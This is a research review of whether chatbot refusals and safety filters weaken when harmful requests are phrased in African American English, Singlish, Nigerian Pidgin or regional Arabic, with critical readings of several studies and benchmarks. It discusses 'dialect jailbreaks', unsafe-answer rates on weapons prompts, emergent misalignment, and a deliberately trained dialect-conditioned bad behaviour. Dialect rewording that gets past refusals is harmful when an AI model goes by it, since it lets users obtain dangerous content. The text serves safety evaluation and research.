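Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran an experiment much like the toy model, with grammar in place of harm. They trained 13 versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, on 20 tasks that involved sorting sentences into two classes. In the training sentences, a grammatical feature and a surface feature always agreed. In one task, for example, every sentence in one class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither property. They then tested the models on sentences in which the two features disagreed. They had pretrained 12 of the models themselves, on between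 1 million and 1 billion words. The other was the public version, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words.

Most versions could identify the grammatical features when no surface cue was available. But when a grammatical feature and a surface cue both predicted the label, the 12 versions pretrained on less data mostly followed the surface cue. Only the public version consistently preferred grammar, and even it often used the surface cue. In the tasks involving "the", it usually followed the grammar even though "the" predicted every training label. In the toy model's terms, more pretraining moved weight from s to h.

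Current chatbots learn from trillions of words, so this trend favours transfer. But whether a request is harmful is much more abstract than whether a verb ends in "-ing", and Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data before they prefer higher-level features. Among surface cues, the models mostly ignored sentence length but strongly preferred a spelling cue, whether the sentence was capitalised like a title. Dialects differ from the standard more in spelling than in sentence length, although not usually in capitalisation.

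Two more recent studies concern agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained a model to stay within its permissions and tested it on 24 new tasks. The training reduced violations even when an equivalent permission was worded differently. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) had models imitate safe and unsafe agents. The models learned both about equally well in training, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. Dialect changes the wording of a request but not the task, so the first study's more encouraging result is the closer parallel. Still, rewording a permission in standard English is a smaller change than rewriting it in another variety.

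### Four predictions

If refusal in dialect fails because it depends on the wording of the safety data, it should fall as a variety gets further from the training variety, provided that the model still understands it. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, report figures that bear on this, although they tested safety filters for image generators, not chatbots. They used GPT-5.4 to convert 2,216 harmful prompts into five English dialects. They then measured how similar each version was to the original with an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that software can compare them. For a comparison, they added random typos to the standard prompts until these were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 30.0% of the standard prompts, and its detection rate changed as follows:

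| Dialect | Similarity to standard version | Change with dialect (points) | Change with matched typos (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | 0.97 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Chicano English | 0.90 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Singlish | 0.90 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| African American English | 0.81 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Jamaican English | 0.70 | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Detection fell most in the most distant dialects, as predicted. Typos had a similar but smaller effect. For Jamaican English, they caused more than half as large a drop as the dialect did, so part of the problem for this filter seems to be unfamiliar text of any kind. The other two text filters do not fit the prediction. They flagged harmful prompts in African American English 15 to 16 points more often than the standard versions, whereas matched typos made them flag fewer. Distance cannot explain this increase, and it is more likely that some dialect features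 raised the filters' scores. A good test of the prediction would therefore measure distance in the cues that a model's refusals depend on, which is much harder than measuring overall similarity.

The loss of refusals should also exceed the general loss of quality in the dialect. Lin and colleagues found some loss even on test questions that did not involve safety. Comparing a loss of accuracy directly with a fall in refusals would be misleading, because the same difficulty affects a refusal rate near 100% and an accuracy near 60% differently. A better test would be to have the model restate each request in standard English, then count refusals only among the requests it restated correctly. If the gap in refusals disappeared, poor comprehension would be the simpler explanation.

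If the toy model is right, a language model that fails to refuse a harmful request in dialect should still represent the harm internally, because h stays at 1 and only the contribution of the wording falls. Researchers can test this by training a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations in standard English, then applying it to dialect. If the classifier stops working, the model may not have recognised the harm at all. The smaller RoBERTa models show that a network can represent a feature without using it.

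Finally, a small amount of dialect safety data should close much of the gap. In the toy model, a harmful dialect example paired with a refusal has h = 1 and s = 0.3, so each training step on it raises the weight on harm more than three times as much as the weight on wording. Warstadt and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced a small share of their training data with sentences in which the cues disagreed. Models pretrained on 1 billion words began to favour grammar when such sentences made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the data, while those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%. Models pretrained on only 1 million words never fully switched, which suggests that a few examples help only after enough pretraining.

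Kim and colleagues found something similar when they trained a text filter on different mixtures of standard English and dialect. With no dialect in the training data, the filter's false-alarm rates for dialects and standard English differed by an average of 11.5 points. The difference fell to 5.2 points with 0.5% dialect and 0.1 points with 1%. Even without dialect data, however, the filter detected harmful prompts almost equally well in every variety, so the added data corrected false alarms, not missed harm. The improvement was probably easier to achieve because the same machine translation process produced the dialect prompts for both training and testing. A chatbot would also need a test on harmless dialect prompts, to check that it doesn't refuse all dialect prompts.

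## Do models refuse less in African American English and Singlish?

Haq and Saldías say that models refuse less in African American English and Singlish. In a paper for FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness in computing, they report that an instruction in dialect cut one model's refusals to nearly zero. They call this a "dialect jailbreak". A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to answer what it would normally decline. Theirs is the most direct published claim about these two dialects, but the paper's own counts show that most of the drop was unrelated to dialect.

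### What the experiment compared

Haq and Saldías took 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion or politics from BOLD, a dataset for studying social bias in generated text. The openings come from Wikipedia and include "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The researchers asked two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond to each opening in one sentence.

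Each sentence opening came with six introductions. In three, the user gave a short bio in standard English, identical except that it described a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive who needed help. The other three had only an instruction to write a one-sentence response. This instruction was written in standard English (the control), African American English or Singlish. The African American English version used forms such as "I'ma", "wif" and "lil'", and the Singlish version used the particle "leh" and ended with "can". The sentence openings were always in standard English.

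Haq and Saldías drafted the dialect instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions, without native speakers. The instructions don't always match those descriptions. Haq and Saldías justify the Singlish instruction partly on the grounds that Singlish tends to drop subject pronouns, but the printed version keeps both of its subjects, "I" and "You".

They explain their results with a "lexical gates" hypothesis, in which a label such as "Black" triggers refusal, and a dialect avoids the trigger because it signals the same identity without the label.

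### Where the fall in refusals came from

Qwen never refused, so the refusal results all come from Gemma. Haq and Saldías counted any reply that failed to complete the task as a refusal. Two people checked 504 replies by hand and found that the automatic count was almost always right. The counts for 2,201 openings per introduction were:

| Introduction | Evasions | Policy refusals | Share of all replies |
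|---|---|---|---|
| Bio, Black user | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Bio, White user | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Bio, Singaporean user | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| No bio, standard English | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| No bio, African American English | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| No bio, Singlish | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

The refusal rate was 5.4% with an instruction in African American English and 4.5% with the control, a plain instruction in standard English. That difference, 19 more refusals, is less than one percentage point and may be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that the dialect got past a safeguard. Replacing the Black user's bio with the African American English instruction lowered the rate from 28.9% to 5.4%, but replacing it with the control lowered the rate slightly further. Removing a White user's bio also lowered the rate, from 20.7% to 4.5%.

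This is hard to see in the paper's statistics because they group the control with the two dialects. Haq and Saldías fitted a logistic regression and labelled all three introductions without a bio as "implicit". The effect they report for "implicit" is −4.17 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 0.015 (e<sup>−4.17</sup>). White users are the reference group, so this coefficient compares the control with the White user's bio, and neither contains any dialect. In the regression's estimates for each dialect against the control, refusals were 0.6 percentage points more likely in African American English and 3.5 points less likely in Singlish.

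In their conclusion, they cite a 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal, which also pools the control with the dialects. In the raw counts, Gemma refused 1,506 of 6,603 times with a bio and 237 of 6,603 times without one, so the odds fell by about 87%, from 0.295 to 0.037. The regression gives a larger figure because it estimates the change for a given sentence opening, and some openings were far more likely to be refused than others. Both figures measure the effect of removing the bio.

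The same grouping affects Haq and Saldías's conclusion about sensitive topics. When given a bio, Gemma was 8.2 percentage points more likely to refuse an opening about politics than one about gender, and this gap disappeared in the "implicit" condition. They conclude that dialect weakens a model's ability to flag sensitive subjects. However, a third of the "implicit" replies were to standard English, and the regression does not estimate the topic gap separately for each dialect.

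### Evasion or safeguard?

Haq and Saldías argue that an evasion, such as asking for the full prompt, denies the user a service just as a policy refusal does. They also argue that confusing prompts cannot explain the evasions, because every introduction was paired with the same sentence openings. For 706 openings, Gemma completed the task with some introductions and refused with others.

This argument works well for comparing the bios, which differ by a single word. The Black user was refused eight points more often than the White user, so a stated identity does affect refusals. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in GPT-5.2, which refused 17.8% of neutral English prompts that named a "Black person" and none of the Swahili equivalents.

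The argument is weaker for the comparison between a bio and no bio. One of the 706 openings was "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", which stops mid-sentence. A model may complete this fragment when it follows a bare instruction, but may ask for the rest when it follows a personal introduction, as if the user had sent the message too early. Haq and Saldías did not include a bio that left out race and nationality, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of stating an identity from the effect of adding a personal introduction.

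Singlish is the exception. The Singlish instruction led to 18 refusals and the control to 100, a difference far too large to be chance. But evasions accounted for 79 of the 82 fewer refusals, and the experiment used only one Singlish instruction. Gemma may have refused less because of the dialect or because that particular sentence was a clearer request for a completion. Using the instruction 2,201 times does not help distinguish these explanations, because its wording was the same every time. A better test would use many different instructions in each dialect and check whether the effect held across them.

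Policy refusals are closer to what most people mean by a safeguard, but there were too few to compare. The control had five, African American English had three and Singlish had two.

Since the prompts were harmless, even a clear fall in refusals would have meant better service rather than weaker safety. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect extends to malicious requests. In this experiment, every sensitive word was in standard English. A harmful request written entirely in dialect would be a different test, because its key words might change too.

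### Are the answers more negative?

Haq and Saldías separately measured the content of the answers with a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to express negative regard, meaning a low opinion of the people it describes. They subtracted the score for the original Wikipedia sentence from the score for each answer. Zero means that the classifier rated the two equally likely to express negative regard, and a positive value means that it rated the answer more likely to do so.

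Answers scored 0.006 higher with the African American English instruction than with the control, and 0.016 higher with the Singlish instruction. The paper describes the Singlish increase as statistically significant. These results are better evidence of a dialect effect than the refusal results because the control is standard English without a bio, and they include answers from Qwen as well as Gemma. But the increases are small for a measure built from probabilities between 0 and 1, and they come from the same single instruction in each dialect.

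The paper also reports that the negativity of answers about politics and religion was closer to Wikipedia's in the "implicit" condition than with a bio. This estimate again mixes dialect with the control. It also leaves out refused prompts. Gemma refused between 19% and 29% of prompts with a bio, so many of the most sensitive openings are missing from that side of the comparison, which the paper lists as a limitation.

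Haq and Saldías interpret higher negative regard as a loss of protection, in which dialect speakers get a "less sanitized" answer. But an accurate sentence about a crime usually scores as more negative than a vague one. Their main example is about a former American congressman who went to prison for misusing campaign funds. They say the dialect instructions produced blunter answers and quote one that mentions his conviction for corruption, but the paper's appendix lists that answer under the standard English control. Gemma's answer to the Singlish instruction does not mention the case.

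There is little sign that the dialect instructions confused the models. Haq and Saldías measured how closely each answer matched the meaning of the Wikipedia text, on a scale with a maximum of about 1. Compared with the control, similarity was about 0.003 lower with African American English and 0.007 higher with Singlish.

### When training ties behaviour to a dialect

In December 2025, one researcher posted a small experiment on whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives worse advice in African American English, regardless of whether it refuses. GPT-5.1 converted open-ended questions from standard English into African American English, and the researcher collected ten answers to each version. GPT-4o then scored the answers for alignment, meaning roughly how well they reflected human values. The scores were nearly identical in the two varieties.

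That is reassuring about this model, but the score does not measure refusals. A model could refuse less often in dialect and still get the same score if its answers were harmless. The experiment tested one family of models on a small set of questions, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

The researcher then tested a version of the model that others had trained on bad medical advice in standard English. Such narrow training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. On most of the questions, this version's answers scored better on average in African American English than in standard English, so the bad behaviour apparently had not carried over fully to the dialect. If harmful behaviour learned in standard English weakens in dialect, a learned refusal could too. This is only weak evidence, because some questions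 did not follow the pattern and the researcher reported no statistical tests.

In a final experiment, the researcher deliberately trained a model on data that paired requests in African American English with bad answers and requests in standard English with good ones. The model then gave markedly worse answers to every test question when the question was in African American English. A model can therefore learn to respond differently to different dialects when its training data pair them with answers of different quality.

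In the toy model of refusal, the deliberately uneven data would make wording the only feature that predicts how the model should behave. Nothing suggests that ordinary safety data systematically pair dialect with harmful answers, and such data do not determine how much wording influences the model. The experiment therefore cannot show what normal safety training does.

### Removing the safeguards from Llama

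Another way to look for a link between dialect and safety training is to compare a model with safeguards to one without them. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, as part of a larger case study on African American English. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions in African American English and standard English, and asked for an explanation in standard English followed by an answer.

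Every model was less accurate on questions in African American English. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science questions, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on logic puzzles. A language model converted the questions using a list of grammatical rules, which may account for some of the loss. When Zhou and colleagues had a sample of 100 questions converted back into standard English, 93.7% kept their original meaning. But one of their converted questions, about computer programming, includes the phrase "can't holler at procedures", which would probably sound unnatural in an exam in any dialect.

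The models seem to understand more of the dialect than their scores reflect. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to act as an experienced teacher and to expect different varieties of English, its accuracy gap shrank from 10.7 to 4.8 points. The instruction taught it no new vocabulary or grammar, so something other than gaps in that knowledge must have caused part of the original difference.

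For the comparison of safeguards, they used Llama 3.1 8B and an "uncensored" version of it, and gave both the questions in African American English:

| Measure | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Readability score (higher is easier) | 57.3 | 63.6 |

The uncensored version of Llama was about as accurate in African American English as the original, so the safeguards do not seem to have affected how well Llama handled the dialect. The uncensored model's explanations were easier to read. Zhou and colleagues had already found that all seven models wrote simpler explanations for questions in African American English, and they suggest that safeguards limit this tendency. To support that, they would also need the uncensored model's results in standard English, where its explanations might have become simpler too. The comparison does not show whether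 the safeguards were weaker in dialect, because the questions were harmless and the researchers did not count refusals.

Another of their results matters for anyone who does want to measure refusals. They asked each model the same questions ten times and calculated the entropy of its answers,

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the ten replies that chose answer i. If all ten replies agree, H is zero, and it rises as they spread over more options. For GPT-4 Turbo it was 0.54 in standard English and 0.90 in African American English, and the other six models were also less consistent in the dialect. If refusals vary in the same way, a single reply to each harmful prompt would give an unreliable estimate of how often a model refuses in dialect.

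### How current models score on Singlish prompts

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) tests models with its *Responsible AI Bench*, which includes 50 harmful prompts from RabakBench. RabakBench draws on Singlish web forums and on prompts that testers wrote to provoke bad answers. The 50 prompts cover hate speech, insults, sexual content, self-harm, violence and misconduct. GovTech uses four settings: a general-purpose chatbot, a physics tutor, a careers adviser and a tool that writes job advertisements.

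Another language model labels each reply "Reject" if it refuses, "Reframe" if it steers the user towards something safe, or "Engage" if it goes along with the request. GovTech's refusal rate counts both "Reject" and "Reframe", so it includes more than outright refusals. In the June 2026 run, 58 models had refusal rates of 76% to 96%, averaging 88%. Among Alibaba's models, Qwen3.7 Max scored 85%, Qwen3.7 Plus 84% and an older reasoning model, Qwen3 235B Thinking, 95%.

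These scores show that current models refuse most harmful Singlish prompts of this kind. We can't tell from them whether models refuse less often in Singlish than in standard English, because GovTech describes no matching set of standard English prompts. A model that scored 88% on the Singlish prompts might score 97% or 80% on the same requests in standard English.

The local settings make it harder to infer a dialect gap from the scores alone. Some of the prompts ask for job advertisements that break Singapore's guidelines on fair employment. A model that interprets Singlish perfectly might still comply with a politely worded request because it has not learned those guidelines. The failure would then come from a missing local norm of conduct rather than from the model's sensitivity to linguistic form.

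The small number of prompts also limits what the benchmark could detect. Even if each model answered all 50 prompts in all four settings, the usual margin of error around a score of 88% would be about plus or minus 4.5 points, and larger if replies to the same prompt tend to agree. A study would need roughly 700 independent prompts in each variety to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 85% at the conventional significance level. Writing every request in both varieties and comparing the pairs would usually reduce that number.

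### Tests that pair harmful prompts

In October 2026, searches of arXiv, a large server for research papers, found no test that gave any chatbot, including the newest models, the same harmful requests in standard English and in either African American English or Singlish. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them, and studies may have appeared elsewhere.

The closest match is the work by Kim and colleagues on the text filters of image generators. The dialects changed the share of harmful prompts that each filter caught as follows:

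| Filter | Caught in standard English | Change in African American English (points) | Change in Singlish (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 30.0% | −3.1 | −1.5 |
| LatentGuard | 37.3% | +15.1 | +4.7 |
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | +16.5 | +2.4 |

Only the results for OpenAI's filter fit the claim that dialect weakens safeguards. The increases for LatentGuard and NSFW-T may not mean that they recognised harm better in dialect, because they also flagged more harmless prompts in both dialects. For all three filters, the changes were smaller in Singlish than in African American English.

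Kim and colleagues had a different model translate every machine-written dialect prompt back into standard English, and found that the prompts' meaning and harmfulness had hardly changed, so lost meaning probably doesn't explain the differences. But this doesn't show that people would write the prompts that way, and no native speakers checked them. Unlike a filter, a chatbot can also fail to help simply because it has misunderstood the request.

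For chatbots, the nearest comparison is with Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that takes most of its vocabulary from English. Linguists generally treat it as a separate language, so it is further from standard English than African American English or Singlish is. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on harmful prompts in English, Pidgin and Yoruba. In both English and Pidgin, the models refused 52% of the prompts that asked for harmful instructions and gave unsafe responses to 27%.

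Refusal rates differed more for prompts about political manipulation, at 40% in English and 32% in Pidgin. This may be because explicit requests for harmful instructions contain words that remain recognisable in Pidgin, while political manipulation depends more on context and phrasing. If so, African American English, which is closer to standard English than Pidgin is, might show no gap for explicit requests and a small one for subtler kinds of harm.

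## Do models refuse less in regional Arabic and Chinese?

Researchers have built a test for Arabic that puts the same harmful requests in the standard variety and in several dialects, which African American English and Singlish lack. Arabic suits such a test because its many regional varieties share one written standard, Modern Standard Arabic, which gives researchers a common baseline for measuring every dialect. An Egyptian and a Moroccan can each make the same request of a chatbot in the standard or in their own variety.

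The two datasets described below cover seven regional varieties between them. Neither treats Arabizi as a variety of its own.

### The same 8,270 requests in six varieties

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) combines harmful prompts from nine existing datasets with 100 new ones about defamation, all in Modern Standard Arabic. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each prompt was harmful and was in the right category, which left 8,270 prompts. Two reviewers independently judged a sample of 500 prompts and agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time. One reviewer judged each of the other prompts.

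Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, then translated every prompt into Saudi, Moroccan, Syrian, Lebanese and Egyptian Arabic, for a total of 49,620 prompts. Gemini at first declined 157 of the translations, but repeated attempts or a second model produced all but two of them. Leaving out all 157 would have removed some of the most harmful prompts from the test.

Native speakers have so far checked only the Egyptian translations, in a sample of 120. On average, they rated them 4.98 out of 5 for keeping the harmful intent and 4.59 for being real Egyptian Arabic rather than standard Arabic with a few words swapped. If the other translations also lean towards the standard language, the benchmark will tend to understate the effect of the dialects as people write them.

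Abdelnasser and colleagues tested three Arabic-centred models, ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1, and one general multilingual model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, labelled each answer safe, unsafe or controversial (harmful depending on the context). The unsafe-response rates below come from the main results, which count controversial answers as unsafe.

### Two measures of change

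The benchmark has eleven named categories of harm, such as violent crimes, privacy and hate. Let U<sub>m,c,d</sub> be the unsafe-response rate of model m on category c in variety d. The model's overall rate in that variety is the plain average over the eleven categories:

Ū<sub>m,d</sub> = (1/11) Σ<sub>c</sub> U<sub>m,c,d</sub>.

Dialect Shift is the difference between this average in a dialect and in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA):

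DS<sub>m,d</sub> = Ū<sub>m,d</sub> − Ū<sub>m,MSA</sub>.

A positive value means more unsafe answers in the dialect. Because it is an average, it can hide categories that move in opposite directions. Category-Specific Dialect Deviation therefore takes the change in one category and subtracts the model's overall shift:

CSDD<sub>m,c,d</sub> = (U<sub>m,c,d</sub> − U<sub>m,c,MSA</sub>) − DS<sub>m,d</sub>.

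For example, Karnak's unsafe-response rate on prompts about indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical or biological ones, rose from 42.9% in standard Arabic to 59.3% in Lebanese Arabic, an increase of about 16.5 percentage points. Karnak's overall Dialect Shift for Lebanese was +5.1, so the deviation for this category is +11.4. A category can become less safe and still have a negative deviation. Karnak's rate for intellectual property (requests for copyrighted or confidential material) rose by 0.6 points in Lebanese, but its deviation is −4.5 because the average category rose by more.

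The plain average gives every category equal weight, but intellectual property has 166 prompts and hate has 1,046, so each intellectual property prompt affects the result about six times as much as each hate prompt. The average also leaves out 3,503 harmful prompts that did not fit any named category.

### Four models, three patterns

The table gives each Arabic-centred model's unsafe-response rate in the standard variety, then its Dialect Shift in percentage points. An asterisk marks shifts that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

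| Model | Rate in standard Arabic | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | −1.3* | +0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.6* | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | +1.5* | +1.1 | +1.3 | +2.2* | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | +2.6* | +4.4* | +4.2* | +5.1* | +3.3* | +3.9 |

Karnak gave more unsafe answers in every dialect. Fanar also tended to give more, but the increase was smaller. ALLaM gave slightly fewer in four of the five dialects, but its average change has a margin of error of 0.9 points, so its rate of unsafe answers may not have changed.

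Abdelnasser and colleagues conclude that a model's results in the standard variety do not predict how its safety will change in dialect. Among the three models in the table, the shift grows with the rate in standard Arabic, but Qwen 3.8 does not fit that pattern. Its rate in standard Arabic was only 1.3%, the lowest of the four, yet it rose to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects, and all five increases were significant. That shift is similar to Karnak's in percentage points but much larger as a ratio, because Qwen's rate more than doubled in every dialect while Karnak's never rose by more than about a quarter.

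Distance from the standard does not explain the results well either. If refusals weakened steadily as wording moved away from the training data, the same dialects should weaken refusals most in every model. Moroccan Arabic, whose vocabulary differs a lot from the standard, did produce Qwen's highest rate across all prompts and ALLaM's only increase. But it produced Fanar's smallest shift, and both Fanar and Karnak did worst in Lebanese.

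### Which kinds of harm changed

The changes were concentrated in a few categories, and the categories differed by model. These are the Category-Specific Dialect Deviations, in percentage points, for the two that moved most:

| Category and model | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property, ALLaM 2 | +13.3 | +16.6 | +8.7 | +6.5 | +7.7 |
| Intellectual property, Fanar 2 | +10.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +8.1 | −0.9 |
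| Intellectual property, Karnak 1 | −1.4 | −4.4 | −7.2 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Indiscriminate weapons, ALLaM 2 | −7.8 | −6.1 | −6.5 | −5.5 | −10.5 |
| Indiscriminate weapons, Fanar 2 | −4.1 | +0.6 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| Indiscriminate weapons, Karnak 1 | +4.8 | +4.2 | +7.9 | +11.4 | +4.5 |

ALLaM's small overall improvement came almost entirely from the weapons prompts, where its unsafe-response rate fell from 19.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 11.4% in the dialects. Without those prompts, its average Dialect Shift is about zero. Its overall unsafe-response rate rose only in Moroccan Arabic, because of the intellectual property prompts, where the rate went from 22.9% to 40.4%. Without those 166 prompts, the Moroccan shift would be about −0.8 instead of +0.9.

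Much of Qwen's increase also came from intellectual property prompts. Its unsafe-response rate on these was 3.0% in the standard variety and between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects, or roughly 5 prompts compared with 29 to 55. This category accounts for at least half of Qwen's average Dialect Shift. Counting all 8,270 prompts equally, Qwen's unsafe-response rate rose from 1.4% to between 2.5% and 3.6%, and its rate for privacy prompts hardly changed. Reproducing copyrighted text when a user writes in dialect is a real weakness, but it is less dangerous than Karnak's increase in unsafe answers about weapons, which occurred in all five dialects.

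The weapons prompts are the best evidence that the cause lies partly in the models. ALLaM and Karnak received the same 231 prompts in the same translations, but their rates of unsafe answers moved in opposite directions. Between standard and Egyptian Arabic, 34 of ALLaM's answers changed from unsafe to safe and 6 from safe to unsafe. Between standard and Lebanese Arabic, 20 of Karnak's answers changed from unsafe to safe and 58 from safe to unsafe. A poor translation could have made a shift larger or smaller, but it would not by itself lower one model's rate and raise another's.

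Individual answers often changed even when the overall rate stayed the same. Karnak's rate for sexual content was the same in Lebanese as in Modern Standard Arabic, yet 90 of the 1,004 prompts went from safe to unsafe and another 90 went from unsafe to safe. The models ran with most randomness removed, so wording probably caused many of these changes and errors by the guard model caused the rest. The reward models reacted to African American English in a similar way, without consistently favouring or penalising it. The benchmark doesn't include a reworded version of each prompt in Modern Standard Arabic for comparison. If an ordinary paraphrase also changed 180 answers, the dialect would have had no special effect on that category.

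### More unsafe answers, or fewer refusals?

Abdelnasser and colleagues report refusals only for all six varieties combined. By Qwen3Guard's labels, ALLaM refused 80% of the prompts, Fanar 69% and Karnak 58%. If no answer was labelled both a refusal and unsafe, then about 22% of ALLaM's remaining answers were labelled unsafe, 30% of Fanar's and 47% of Karnak's.

Without refusal rates for each variety, the cause of a shift is unclear. Karnak may have refused less often in Lebanese, or it may have refused just as often but given more harmful content when it did answer. ALLaM may have refused more weapons prompts in dialect, or it may have understood fewer of them and given useless answers. Poor comprehension is plausible because ALLaM is by far the smallest of the models, with 7 billion parameters to Karnak's 41 billion. The refusal labels are also unreliable, as they matched human labels for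 only 72.6% of a sample of 1,440 answers. All the prompts were harmful, so the benchmark cannot measure over-refusal.

Qwen3Guard was better at judging whether an answer was safe. It agreed with human labels on 84.7% of the same sample and caught 89% of the answers that people considered unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 23% of them and PolyGuard caught 7%. Llama Guard 4 also found more unsafe answers from Qwen 3.8 in every dialect than in the standard variety, but PolyGuard found no consistent difference. PolyGuard missed nearly all the unsafe answers in the sample, so its result is weak evidence against a shift.

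Human labellers judged about 22% of the answers that Qwen3Guard flagged in the sample to be safe. Across the three Arabic-centred models, Qwen3Guard rated more than half of all the answers it flagged as only "controversial". Flagging errors could explain Fanar's average shift of 1.5 points, but they are less likely to explain Karnak's shift of 3.9 points.

People classified 98.5% of the sampled answers as Modern Standard Arabic, although five-sixths of the prompts were in a regional variety. The guard model might judge dialect less accurately than the standard, but with so few answers in dialect, this could have created only a small false shift. The guard may also be less accurate in Arabic than in English, but that would affect all six varieties.

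### Prompts written by native speakers

For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write prompts instead of using machine translation. Over six weeks, regional teams wrote 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. About 80% were harmful and the rest were harmless, often on the same subjects.

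They sent 500 of the prompts to seven chatbots, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar v2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 0.2% |

These figures are weak evidence that dialect poses little danger, because a person who checked 242 of the answers agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 77.7% of them. They disagreed on about 54 answers, while GPT-5.2 had flagged just 60 of the full 3,500. Zaghouani and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 tended to miss unsafe answers more than it raised false alarms, and they treat the rates as conservative. Even a few misses make a large difference when the reported rate is this low. If GPT-5.2 overlooked harm in 5% of the answers it passed as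 safe, a reported rate of 1% would correspond to a true rate of about 6%.

Raw agreement can also flatter a judge, because two people who labelled nearly everything "safe" would agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.44, which implies a chance agreement of about 60%. GPT-5.2 therefore closed a bit less than half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The figures also imply that the checked sample contained a larger share of flagged answers than the full set did, so its error rate cannot simply be applied to all 3,500 answers to get a corrected rate.

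Fanar's results depend heavily on the prompts and the judge. Its second version gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time here and 9.2% of the time on *SalamahBench*, with Qwen3Guard as the judge and controversial answers counted as unsafe. With Llama Guard 4 as the judge, the *SalamahBench* figure was 2.7%.

Even with accurate labels, we could not tell whether dialect weakens refusal, because Zaghouani and colleagues do not break down the chatbots' results by variety. Modern Standard Arabic accounts for nearly half of their dataset. If the 500 prompts had the same mix, good results in Modern Standard Arabic could hide much worse results in one dialect. The experiment does make a general collapse of safety in regional Arabic unlikely.

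### Detecting harm in Moroccan Arabic

Zaghouani and colleagues do give results by dialect for classifiers, which label prompts rather than answer them. The best was MARBERTv2, a language model pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets, many in dialect. Zaghouani and colleagues trained it further on 70% of their prompts and tested it on another 20%. The scores below are F1 averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags.

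| Variety | Prompts in the dataset | F1: safe or unsafe | F1: type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 11,619 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 984 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Moroccan prompts were about a tenth of the test set but produced around 60 of the classifier's 143 errors in telling safe from unsafe. There were more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian, Palestinian or Algerian ones, so a shortage of examples in the safety data does not explain the errors. Zaghouani and colleagues think the likely reason is that the pretraining text contained little North African Arabic. If so, the classifier understands the dialect poorly, and adding ordinary Moroccan text might help more than adding safety examples.

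The high scores for Palestinian and Algerian may overstate how well the classifier recognises harm. In both dialects, every safe prompt in the dataset is about sexual topics and none of the unsafe ones are, so a classifier could separate them by subject alone. The Moroccan prompts are harder because the safe and unsafe ones share subjects such as self-harm and harassment. But the standard Arabic prompts share subjects in the same way, and the classifier scored 0.96 on them, so the gap between Moroccan and standard Arabic is probably real.

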